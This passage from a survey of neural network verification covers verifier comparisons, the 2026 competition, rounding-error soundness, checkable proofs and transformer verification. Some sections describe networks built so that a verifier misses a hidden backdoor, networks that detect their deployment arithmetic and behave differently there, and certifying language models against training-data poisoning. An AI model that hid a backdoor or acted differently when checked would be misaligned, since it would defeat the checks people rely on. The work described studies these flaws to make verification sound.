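A ranking by total score can hide tools that do well on particular problems. König looked for such strengths by running eight complete verifiers on 79 networks from the literature, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. He checked 100 images per network, mainly at ε = 0.012, with a limit of one hour per query. Unlike the competition teams, he left every tool at its default settings, as an ordinary user probably would. The experiments took about 16 CPU years and one GPU year.

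The table gives the number of instances solved out of 2,500 for each dataset, for networks that use only ReLUs:

| Verifier | Processor | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 |
| At least one of these five | CPU | 1,913 | 972 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
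| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| At least one of these three | GPU | 2,308 | 2,364 |

No verifier was best on both datasets. α,β-CROWN led on MNIST, but BaDNB solved 504 more instances than it did on CIFAR-10.

To measure what each tool adds to the others, König computed its marginal contribution, the number of instances that only this tool solved:

MC(v) = s(V) − s(V without v),

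where s counts the instances that at least one verifier in a set solves. This number can be misleading when two tools are similar. α,β-CROWN had a marginal contribution of zero on MNIST, although it solved the most instances, because MN-BaB or BaDNB also solved every one of them. König therefore also used the Shapley value, which averages a tool's contribution over every order in which the tools could join the set. By that measure α,β-CROWN came first on MNIST.

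A portfolio runs several verifiers on the same problem and takes the first answer. König combined the two best CPU tools for each dataset and gave each half an hour, so the total computing time matched the hour given to a single tool. On MNIST, VeriNet and nnenum together solved 1,817 instances, 18 more than VeriNet alone. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone.

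König concludes that the best verifiers strongly complement each other, but the portfolios gained only 1% and 5% over the best single tool. Someone who already knows which verifier suits a network therefore gains little from adding a second one. Because the choice of tool matters a great deal in his results, a portfolio is more useful to someone who doesn't know which to choose.

Some of the differences also have little to do with the algorithms. Neurify failed on many MNIST networks because it couldn't read their input format, and α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB stopped with unexplained errors on many CIFAR-10 instances. Such failures are as bad as timeouts for users, though a developer might be able to fix them quickly.

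The best tool also depended on ε and on cost. Marabou did poorly at small ε but was competitive at large ε on MNIST. Across nine values of ε, it solved 784 MNIST instances that no other CPU tool could. König also compared the tools at equal cost, using Amazon's prices, so the GPU tools got about 77 seconds per query instead of an hour. The GPU tools were still the cheapest choice in many cases, but Marabou solved the most MNIST instances that no other tool could solve.

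These experiments used older versions of the tools. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all but 209 of the 3,373 instances, so a portfolio could have solved at most 7% more.

### Tuning and the choice of benchmarks

Competition teams know most of the problems in advance. In 2026, people proposed benchmarks from April to June, and teams submitted their tools in July. Proposers supply a script that generates instances from a random seed. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 teams had to lock their settings before the final test sets became public. These measures keep teams from preparing for particular images, but teams can still adapt a tool to a network. Some instances, such as those for the collision-avoidance networks, never change.

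Teams use this freedom to different degrees. NNV's developers choose a method for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. α,β-CROWN's team publishes a separate version for reproducing its competition results and asks people to use the main version for everything else. A user with a new network may therefore get worse results than the rankings suggest. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning in future competitions.

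The teams also vote on the benchmarks, and one enters the regular track if at least half of the teams choose it. This could favour problems that many tools already handle. A report on a sister competition for networks inside control systems, led by Sasaki, acknowledges that its choice of benchmarks may help some tools more than others.

Teams can also propose benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN's team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 in 2026. These seven don't explain its win, because α,β-CROWN got full marks on all of the other 17 and lost points only on three of the seven.

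One of those three contains 200 instances about vision transformers, a type of image classifier. The team had removed every image for which an attack found a counterexample, and no tool found one for the rest. A program that always answered "holds" would therefore have received full marks. ACT answered "holds" for all 200 instances and came first, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT did much worse on most other image benchmarks. It may have proved all 200 instances here, but this benchmark can't show whether it did.

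Old benchmarks also become too easy. Nine tools solved all 60 instances of LinearizeNN, a benchmark about an aircraft taxiing system. Li and Nguyen designed Relusplitter to make such problems useful again. One way to add unstable neurons without changing what a network computes is to replace ReLU(z) with

ReLU(ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c).

The first inner ReLU minus the second equals z − c for every z. But if c lies inside the range of z, both inner neurons are unstable.

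In the small example from the first section, both neurons are active on the smaller region, where x1 is between 0.5 and 1 and x2 is between −0.25 and 0.25, so the triangle relaxation gives the exact maximum of y, which is 2. Rewriting the first neuron with c = 0.75, the middle of its range, raises the bound to 2.25. A verifier could prove y ≤ 2.1 immediately for the original network but would have to split a neuron for the rewritten one.

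The 2026 benchmark contains 120 instances, some from four older benchmarks and some rewritten to be harder. The rewritten instances have three times the usual time limit. SuperSimple solved 52 of the 120 and PyRAT solved 94. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all of them, so even the harder instances are now too easy for these two tools.

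## Rounding errors, faulty verifiers and checkable proofs, 2020 to 2026

A verifier's guarantee assumes exact arithmetic and bug-free code. But most verifiers, like the networks they check, compute with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. Rounding errors and bugs can make a verifier report "holds" for a property that the running network violates.

### Sums that depend on their order

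The usual 32-bit format stores about seven decimal digits. Just above 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, it can represent only even numbers, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 changes nothing. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Suppose the output layer of the small example also adds these three constants to y. In exact arithmetic the output is y + 1, which has a maximum of 3. A verifier that adds the constants in the first order loses the 1, finds a maximum of 2 and reports that the output never exceeds 2.5. But a program that runs the network and adds them in the second order outputs 3 at the input (1, 0).

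Rounding can also make a function decrease where its exact version does not. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(1 + |x|). It never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.0000029.

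### Fooling complete verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited rounding errors in ordinary trained networks. They adjusted images until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, could only just prove them robust. They then searched for allowed inputs so close to a change of class that rounding in the network's own computation could change the result, and found counterexamples to properties that MIPVerify had "proved". They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong answers.

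Those counterexamples depended on tiny margins. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) showed that the error can be large. They built networks with weights of very different sizes, so that small numbers vanish when the verifier adds them to large ones, as the 1 does above. They used this to make MIPVerify miss a backdoor, a pattern in the input that makes the network misbehave. Slightly perturbing the weights defeated this attack, but they expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

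Both papers are consistent with the theorem that MIPVerify's method is complete in exact arithmetic, but they show that the program is neither sound nor complete.

A verifier can protect its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting interval always contains the exact output, but the deployed network may not produce the exact output. In the example, a verifier that subtracts the large constants first gets 1 without any rounding, so its interval contains only 1. A deployed program that uses the other order gets 0, which lies outside the interval.

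*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes between bounding the exact output and bounding the output of the deployed program. To demonstrate the difference, it builds networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and behave differently in deployment. All the verifiers it tests are vulnerable. It also argues that covering the deployed program is computationally much harder. Hardware and software libraries can add the same numbers in different orders, and on some systems the order varies from run to run.

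### Verifying the code that runs the network

Another option is to verify the network's program code. Software verifiers for C can model floating-point arithmetic exactly as the code uses it. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew in advance whether each program satisfied its property, because they had either built it that way or worked out the answer separately, for example by trying every input.

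On average, the software verifiers gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3% and no definite answer for the other 86%. More than one in five of their definite answers were wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

One difficulty is that C doesn't specify exactly how functions such as the hyperbolic tangent round their results. Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for these functions, but this helped very little. Most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the release of the first NeuroCodeBench, so part of the problem may be that few developers had worked on this kind of code. For now, the tools that model the deployed arithmetic cannot handle networks as large as those α,β-CROWN can handle.

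### Tests with known answers

Exact arithmetic would remove a verifier's own rounding errors, but it wouldn't fix ordinary bugs such as a wrong sign in a formula or a misread input file. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer note that verification tools have more than 20,000 lines of code and that there have been several reports of soundness bugs.

Such bugs are hard to notice on most benchmarks because nobody knows the right answer. If a verifier wrongly reports "holds" and no other tool finds a counterexample, the mistake looks like a success. SoundnessBench avoids this problem by using networks with planted counterexamples that attacks miss, so any "holds" answer for one of these instances must be wrong. Zhou and colleagues report that the benchmark exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

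SAT ReLU networks encode logical formulas, much like the networks in the proofs that verification is NP-hard. Whoever generates the formula can choose whether it has a solution, which determines whether the network has a counterexample. NeuroCodeBench includes 96 of these networks as C programs, 48 safe and 48 unsafe, so a tool that always gives the same answer gets half of them wrong.

These tests can reveal a bug, but passing them doesn't prove that a verifier has none. A verifier that returns "unknown" for every planted counterexample makes no mistake on SoundnessBench, and a bug that affects only one type of layer won't appear if the test networks don't use that type of layer.

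### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues count the answers in the regular track that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate had 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. The other five tools had none.

The count combines very different failures, since a tool may have "proved" a false property or found a real violation but written the counterexample incorrectly. Agate, which its developer describes as an early version, got no credit for any "violated" answer although it uses attacks. This suggests that many of its 955 failures came from how it reported counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on a single benchmark, so those 86 may share one cause.

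The count also misses any wrong "holds" answer that no other tool refuted. Even SobolBox, which guesses its "holds" answers, had only two penalties, so a low count is weak evidence that a tool is sound.

The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, which could make a true property look false. In the small example, y ≤ 2 holds, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 a tool could submit the input (1.0001, 0), just outside the square, where y = 2.0002. The competition could then have accepted both "holds" and "violated" as correct.

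In 2026, the input had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers ran it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and used the output to classify the answer:

| Submitted input | Output from ONNX Runtime | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Violates the property | Full points, and "holds" answers from other tools count as wrong |
| Allowed | Violates it only with a tolerance of 0.0001 | Full points, but no penalty for other tools |
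| Not allowed, or output outside the tolerance | – | Counts as incorrect |

Two tools can still earn full points for opposite answers if the output is within the tolerance. The reference output is itself rounded, so a different runtime could classify a borderline counterexample differently. The rule makes the decision reproducible, but it defines a violation by one rounded computation, while most tools prove properties of the network in exact arithmetic.

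### A proof that another program can check

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended Marabou so that users could check its "holds" answers as well as its counterexamples. The extended version produces proofs of its "holds" answers that a much simpler program can check. Farkas' lemma guarantees that if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction, and the list of weights serves as the certificate.

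Take the property y ≤ 2.5 in the small example. Marabou would look for an input with y ≥ 2.5, and splitting on z1 and then z2 leaves three cases. If both neurons are active, the constraints include these equations:

y − r1 − r2 = 0

r1 − z1 = 0

r2 − z2 = 0

z1 − x1 − x2 = 0

z2 − x1 + x2 = 0

Adding them with a weight of 1 each cancels almost everything and leaves y − 2·x1 = 0. But y is at least 2.5 and x1 is at most 1, so the left side is at least 0.5 and cannot be zero. The certificate for this case is therefore (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The other two cases need fewer equations:

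| Case | Weighted sum | Smallest possible left side |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | y − r1 − r2 = 0 | 2.5 − 0 − 2 = 0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | y − r2 − x1 − x2 = 0 | 2.5 − 0 − 1 − 1 = 0.5 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | y − 2·x1 = 0 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 |

The first row also uses the bound r2 ≤ 2, which follows from z2 ≤ 2 and the definition of a ReLU. That definition isn't a linear equation, so a weighted sum cannot justify the bound. The proof records this step as a lemma, with a certificate for z2 ≤ 2 and the name of the rule that turns it into a bound on r2.

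The full proof is a copy of the search tree with one certificate at each leaf. To check it, a program does the following:

1. Compare the constraints at the root with the original problem.
2. Confirm that the two branches of every split cover both states of the neuron.
3. Confirm that every lemma follows from a rule on a fixed list.
4. Add up the equations at each leaf with the given weights and confirm the contradiction.

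The checker doesn't have to choose splits, solve linear programs or divide, and avoiding division makes rounding less of a problem. But the proof can be enormous, because the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A method that gave every true property a proof of polynomial size would show that NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 queries about the collision-avoidance networks. Marabou proved 113 properties, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected the certificates of only 77 leaves, which affected 16 proofs. An SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic then proved each of these leaves in under 20 seconds, confirming Marabou's answers despite the faulty certificates.

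Recording the proofs increased running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them usually took less time than finding them. The full slowdown was greater, because Isac and colleagues turned off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs. Two years later, *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still described the proof mode as compatible with only some of the tool's features.

### Making proofs smaller

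Marabou records lemmas as it finds them, before it is clear whether the proof will need them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing the unnecessary ones. Starting from each leaf, the method traces the lemmas that the certificate uses and those they depend on, directly or indirectly, then deletes the rest.

It then looks for lemmas that the proof uses but does not need. In the case z1 ≤ 0 above, suppose Marabou already had the looser bound r2 ≤ 2.3 before it derived r2 ≤ 2. With the old bound, the left side is still at least 2.5 − 0 − 2.3 = 0.2, so the contradiction remains and the lemma can be removed. With an old bound of 3, the proof would need the lemma.

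One version of the method first tries to remove lemmas that depend on many others, because removing such a lemma can make the others unnecessary too. The table gives this version's average results, where proof size is the number of certificates for leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking before (s) | Checking after (s) | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
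| Collision avoidance | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.37 | 8.15 | +8.4% |
| Control systems (cersyve) | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.77 | 2.77 | +20.2% |
| Image classifier (CORA) | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633.47 | 365.32 | +10.0% |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.67 | 1.89 | −1.4% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 | 0.11 | +7.3% |
| safeNLP | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.89 | 0.97 | +8.1% |

The method helped most where memory was the limiting factor. With 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours per query, the original proof-producing version decided 123 of the 180 collision-avoidance queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. Deleting only the unused lemmas raised the total to 151 and eliminated the memory failures. The version in the table decided 140, so smaller proofs didn't always lead to more decided queries.

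Even 151 is low compared with the result for α,β-CROWN, which decided every collision-avoidance instance in the 2026 competition. However, α,β-CROWN had a graphics processor, while Marabou had one processor core. Users who want checkable proofs still have to use a much slower verifier.

### Checking the checker

Marabou's original checker is an ordinary C++ program that uses floating point, so it too could contain errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement that uses exact arithmetic in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. They also proved in Imandra that if the checker accepts a proof, the constraints at the root have no solution.

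They tested it on two sets of small networks, using only proofs under 5 megabytes. Both checkers accepted every proof, but their speeds were very different:

| Benchmark | ReLUs | Proofs | Marabou, solving (s) | Original checker (s) | Imandra checker (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle collisions | 137 | 276 | 5.40 | 0.003 | 24.64 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 | 0.03 | 26.72 |

The Imandra checker took nearly five times as long as Marabou needed to solve the problem, and hundreds to thousands of times as long as the original checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute this mainly to exact arithmetic and to data structures that make the program easier to prove correct but slower to run.

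The experiments also left out the lemmas that Marabou derives from ReLUs. The Imandra checker can process these lemmas, but nobody had yet proved that part of the checker correct. Marabou relies on the lemmas for larger problems, so the strongest guarantee to date covers only small ones.

### Proofs from other verifiers

Marabou did not enter the 2026 competition, and its proofs do not help users of the leading tools. Duong and Nguyen, who develop NeuralSAT with Dwyer, propose their own method for generating and checking proofs. This would be particularly useful for NeuralSAT, because a checker could help show whether its penalties came from false proofs or badly reported counterexamples.

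Some verifiers replace the network with a smaller one whose outputs enclose those of the original. A proof about the smaller network applies to the original only if the enclosure is valid, so *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proving the property and the enclosure separately. Producing proofs is also difficult for networks with smooth activations, because verifiers have to approximate these activations and Marabou doesn't produce proofs for the approximations.

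Bound propagation might be easier to check than its complexity suggests. The slopes and multipliers that β-CROWN finds for a case determine a bound, so a checker could recalculate that bound with exact arithmetic instead of searching for new values. It would also have to check the bounds on the hidden neurons, which the slopes depend on. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs for "holds" answers as a long-term goal for the competition.

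### What a checked proof still assumes

A checker confirms that a set of constraints has no solution, but the user still has to trust that these constraints describe the right network and property. Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording the proof, so a mistake at that stage would go unnoticed. In the Imandra experiments, Marabou solved some queries during this stage and produced no proof for them. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their guarantee to the original specification, but their current theorem takes the constraints as given. The user also has to trust Imandra itself.

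Even a perfect translation describes a network that computes with real numbers. In the small example, every case left a gap of 0.5, far larger than the rounding error normally produced by two neurons and a sum. The property y ≤ 2 leaves no gap, and in networks like those of Zombori and colleagues, rounding errors can be as large as the outputs. To cover the deployed program, a proof must also include a bound on the program's rounding errors, for the precision and order of operations it uses, and show that the gap is larger than this bound.

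## Larger networks and wider specifications, 2020 to 2026

Most of the proofs described so far concern ReLU networks and local robustness. Since 2020, researchers have tried to extend verification to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and to properties that local robustness does not cover, such as how a controller behaves over time.

### Why attention is hard to bound

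A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector. An attention layer then combines information from different tokens:

1. For each token, compute three vectors, the query, the key and the value. Each is a linear function of the token's vector.
2. Score every pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query and the other's key.
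3. Turn a token's scores s₁, s₂, … into weights exp(sⱼ)/Σ exp(sₖ), which are positive and add up to 1. This step is the softmax.
4. Output the average of the values, using these weights.

The linear layers of a ReLU network multiply uncertain quantities only by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, in both step 2 and step 4.

Suppose the small example multiplied z1 and z2 instead of applying ReLUs. The product equals x1² − x2², so it lies between −1 and 1 on the square. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4, because it uses only the ranges of z1 and z2, which are each −2 to 2.

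Linear bounds can do better. Take the smaller region from the first section, where x1 is between 0.5 and 1, x2 is between −0.25 and 0.25, and both z1 and z2 lie between 0.25 and 1.25. Neither z1 − 0.25 nor 1.25 − z2 is ever negative, so their product isn't either. Multiplying it out gives

z1·z2 ≤ 1.25·z1 + 0.25·z2 − 0.3125 = 1.5·x1 + x2 − 0.3125 ≤ 1.4375.

Swapping z1 and z2 gives a second bound with −x2 in place of x2. Together, the two bounds give an upper limit of 1.1875, compared with the true maximum of 1. The original network is linear on this region, but the product is still curved, so a verifier can only keep dividing the ranges, as GenBaB does.

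Softmax is difficult to bound because every weight depends on all the scores. Suppose a token has two scores, each between −1 and 1. Each weight then lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both values being weighted are 1, the output is exactly 1, because the weights add up to 1. Interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent, so it gives the output a range from 0.24 to 1.76.

### From sentiment classifiers to language models

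In 2020, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues published *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, which presented the first verification algorithm for this architecture. They extended linear bound propagation to products and softmax and applied it to networks that classify sentences as positive or negative. Their bounds were much tighter than those from interval arithmetic.

Later work has concentrated on the dot products. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two kinds of linear bound with adjustable parameters. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) note that existing methods are fast but often too loose, and propose a more precise one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses constrained polynomial zonotopes, which describe values as polynomials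 in the error terms instead of weighted sums of them. These zonotopes can represent x1² − x2² exactly, but softmax still needs an approximation.

The transformers in the competition are small. Ladner and colleagues describe two image classifiers with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, which have two or three layers and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately made them shallow and narrow. It also replaced the usual layer normalization, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalization, which is linear once training ends. Even so, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the properties at ε = 1/255 undecided, partly because the team had removed images that a simple CROWN-like method could prove robust.

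Language models are thousands of times larger. Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, from the group behind NeuralSAT, presented *ZonoGPT* (2026) as a step towards an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain is a kind of set that a verifier can pass through a network. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Ladner and Althoff write that the verifiers they use do not yet scale to a full language model.

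### Why parameter counts mislead

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 2,000 times as many as either vision transformer. The changes allowed in its 18 instances range from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values.

If only one colour value can change, the allowed inputs form a line segment, however large the network is. Most neurons may keep the same sign along the whole segment. In the small example, if x2 stays at 0 and only x1 changes, then z1 = z2 = x1, so both neurons switch at the same point and there are two cases instead of four. Verifying VGG16 under such a change shows that a verifier can process a very large network, but not that it can handle many independent changes at once.

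Other benchmarks show the same thing:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Indoor camera images (MetaRoom) | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |

The image generators have only five inputs, although they have up to 68 million parameters and some contain a vision transformer. MetaRoom has thousands of inputs, but they change very little, because the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Every bound takes longer to compute on a larger network, but the number of inputs that change, how far they change and the kinds of layer can matter more than size.

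### Properties that compare two runs

For given ε and δ, global robustness requires

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ whenever ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε,

for all x and x′ in a region. A cruise controller should have this property, because similar traffic situations should lead to similar control actions.

In the small example with ε = 0.1, the outputs of two such runs differ by at most 0.2. Bounding each run separately is useless here. Both outputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 2, so the bound on their difference would be 2. A better method tracks the differences themselves. Write Δ for the first run's value minus the second's. Then Δz1 and Δz2 lie between −0.2 and 0.2. A ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference, so Δr lies between 0 and Δz, and a straight line bounds it from above:

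Δr ≤ (Δz + 0.2)/2.

Adding the two neurons gives Δy ≤ Δx1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* presents SABRE, which tightens such bounds by splitting on the sign of a difference. If Δz1 ≤ 0, the bound falls to 0.2. If Δz1 ≥ 0, the bound stays at 0.3 until the verifier also splits on the sign of Δz2, which lowers it to 0.2 in both cases. The search tree has the same shape as the one for y ≤ 2.5.

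These splits don't make the method complete, because when Δz is positive, Δr can still be anything from 0 to Δz, depending on whether the neuron is active in each run. On 817 problems, SABRE solved more instances than methods that split individual neurons, and did so faster.

Monotonicity is also a property of two runs. For example, a network that estimates how many database records match a query should give a larger estimate when the query covers a larger range. The competition's benchmark on networks for databases and video streaming includes such properties.

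### Controllers and guarantees over time

Scheibler and colleagues added a copy of the network for every time step, so they could analyse only short periods. Newer work avoids this by proving a property of a single step that implies a guarantee for all later steps.

One example is forward invariance. A second network, called a certificate, marks some states of the system as safe. The verifier must prove that every marked state satisfies the safety constraint and that the controller never moves the system from a marked state to an unmarked one. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe forever. The competition's cersyve benchmark tests this on control tasks with two to six state variables. Its developers combine the controller and the equations of motion into one network so that ordinary verifiers can process it.

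A Lyapunov function gives a stronger guarantee. It is lowest at the target state, and if it falls at every step, the system moves towards the target. The competition has 80 such instances for a quadrotor drone that moves in two dimensions. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each proved 68 of them and found counterexamples to the other 12. No other tool proved any, although the network has only 275 parameters.

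The drone model in these proofs is itself a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations of motion. The guarantee applies to a physical drone only if the approximation error is small enough, and the benchmark doesn't include a proof of that.

### Writing the property down

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's standard language for stating properties, assumed a single network with one input and one output. To compare two runs of a network, users had to merge two copies of it into one file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that the merged file is not the one that will run in practice, and that verifiers cannot share bounds between the copies. Version 1.0 also had no precise grammar, so tools accepted different variants.

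In version 2.0, a query can name several networks, state that two of them are the same, and refer to hidden neurons. It also declares the type of every number, such as 32-bit floating point, so it is clear whether rounding is part of the problem.

Giving the language an exact meaning was harder, because a query refers to a network in a separate ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any network format must supply, such as its number types and the function each network computes. They call this list a network theory and define VNN-LIB in terms of it. If ONNX changes, only the entries for ONNX need updating. They also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that it is consistent.

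Uptake was quick. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of the 2026 competition had a 2.0 version, and four in the extended track had only that version.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the field needs more than better algorithms. The property that developers use in training may differ from the one they verify, and the network that runs may differ from the one in the proof. The paper proposes writing a single specification that a compiler would translate into both the training objective and the verifier's query. Two prototype languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, already produce queries for verifiers and make specifications much shorter. Local robustness takes one line of mathematics, but a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB 1.0 for one of the competition's digit classifiers.

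A better specification language prevents mistakes in translating a property, but the property itself can still be wrong. When 35 collision-avoidance networks violated Reluplex's property 2, the query expressed the property correctly, but the engineers had specified the wrong property.

### From pixels to meaning

Local robustness is easy to justify for images because changing a pixel by 1/255 doesn't change what a picture shows. Text has no equally good equivalent. Researchers usually let every number in a token's vector change by up to ε, but most of the resulting vectors don't correspond to any word.

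The safeNLP benchmark shows how much a proof about text can leave out. Its developers started with sentences such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and rewrote each one in several ways with the same meaning. They then turned these versions into vectors of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them. The property to be proved is that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly.

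The box can miss other ways of asking the same question, and it can contain points that no sentence produces. Of the 1,080 properties, 662 are false, but a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers and may be one of these points. The proofs also don't cover the much larger language model that turns sentences into vectors. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference between the real problem and the network's numerical inputs and outputs the embedding gap.

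Specifying a good answer is harder still. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) addresses attackers who tamper with a language model's training data. Its method splits the data into parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on every token. The method can certify that a limited amount of tampering won't make the system produce a particular harmful phrase, such as an instruction to mix bleach with ammonia. The certificate covers only that exact sequence of tokens, so an attacker could still aim for the same advice in other words. With 500 models, the method is also too slow for real-time answers.

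Like a picture of a cat, a harmless answer has no mathematical definition. A developer could train a second network to recognise harm and verify the model against it, but any mistakes in the second network would carry over to the proof. The same answer can also be harmless for one person and dangerous for another.

### The dispute over proofs for advanced AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose building advanced AI systems around proofs. Their co-authors include Clark Barrett, who helped to develop Reluplex, and Christian Szegedy, whose group discovered adversarial examples. Their framework has three parts:

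- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

One reason for this approach is that a capable system could behave differently in situations that nobody tested. An AI system could write a program or a plan for the verifier to check, so the proposal doesn't depend on verifying the inside of a huge network. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, and the world model can allow for uncertainty about how the world works.

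Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that such proofs can establish little about the physical world. A proof concerns symbols in a model, and Dickson argues that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model precisely. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a model of its effects on the human body. Even with a good model, a verifier would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions.

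Both sides accept that a proof is only as reliable as its world model, but they disagree about whether anyone can build models that are accurate or conservative enough for the dangers that matter. The drone benchmark is a very small version of the proposal, with a network as the world model and stability as the specification. It supports the claim that the method can work for a simple machine with well-understood physics. It provides little evidence about systems that act on people through language, for which neither a world model nor a specification exists.

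### Using an understanding of the network

Most verifiers work without any explanation of how a network computes its answer, but a good explanation can shorten a proof. In the small example, knowing that y is convex made it possible to check four corners instead of searching.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) tests this idea on small transformers that output the largest of K numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network's parts do. The aim is to prove a lower bound on accuracy over a whole distribution of inputs, rather than a property of every input in a region. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, that takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs.

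These transformers mostly pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the one that gets the most. This lets a proof cover many inputs at once. For a given largest number, it bounds how much attention the smaller ones could take away, instead of checking every combination. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of building such proofs on 151 trained networks. Proofs that used more understanding of the network were shorter, and more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds. Because of this second result, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for measuring how accurate and simple an explanation is.

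The main obstacle is noise, meaning the differences that always remain between the explanation and the network's actual weights. These differences have no pattern that a proof could use, so the proof has to assume the worst for each of them, and these allowances add up. The networks were also extremely simple, with one attention layer and none of the feedforward layers that language models have between attention layers.

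In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the idea to networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group. For the group they studied most closely, their proofs took about a third as long as checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

Ladner and Althoff approach the connection from the other side, using a verifier to test an explanation. To interpret a language model, researchers often train a replacement for part of it, in which only a few neurons are active at a time and each has a meaning that people can name. One kind, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), reconstructs the numbers h that pass through a layer. Ladner and Althoff try to prove that

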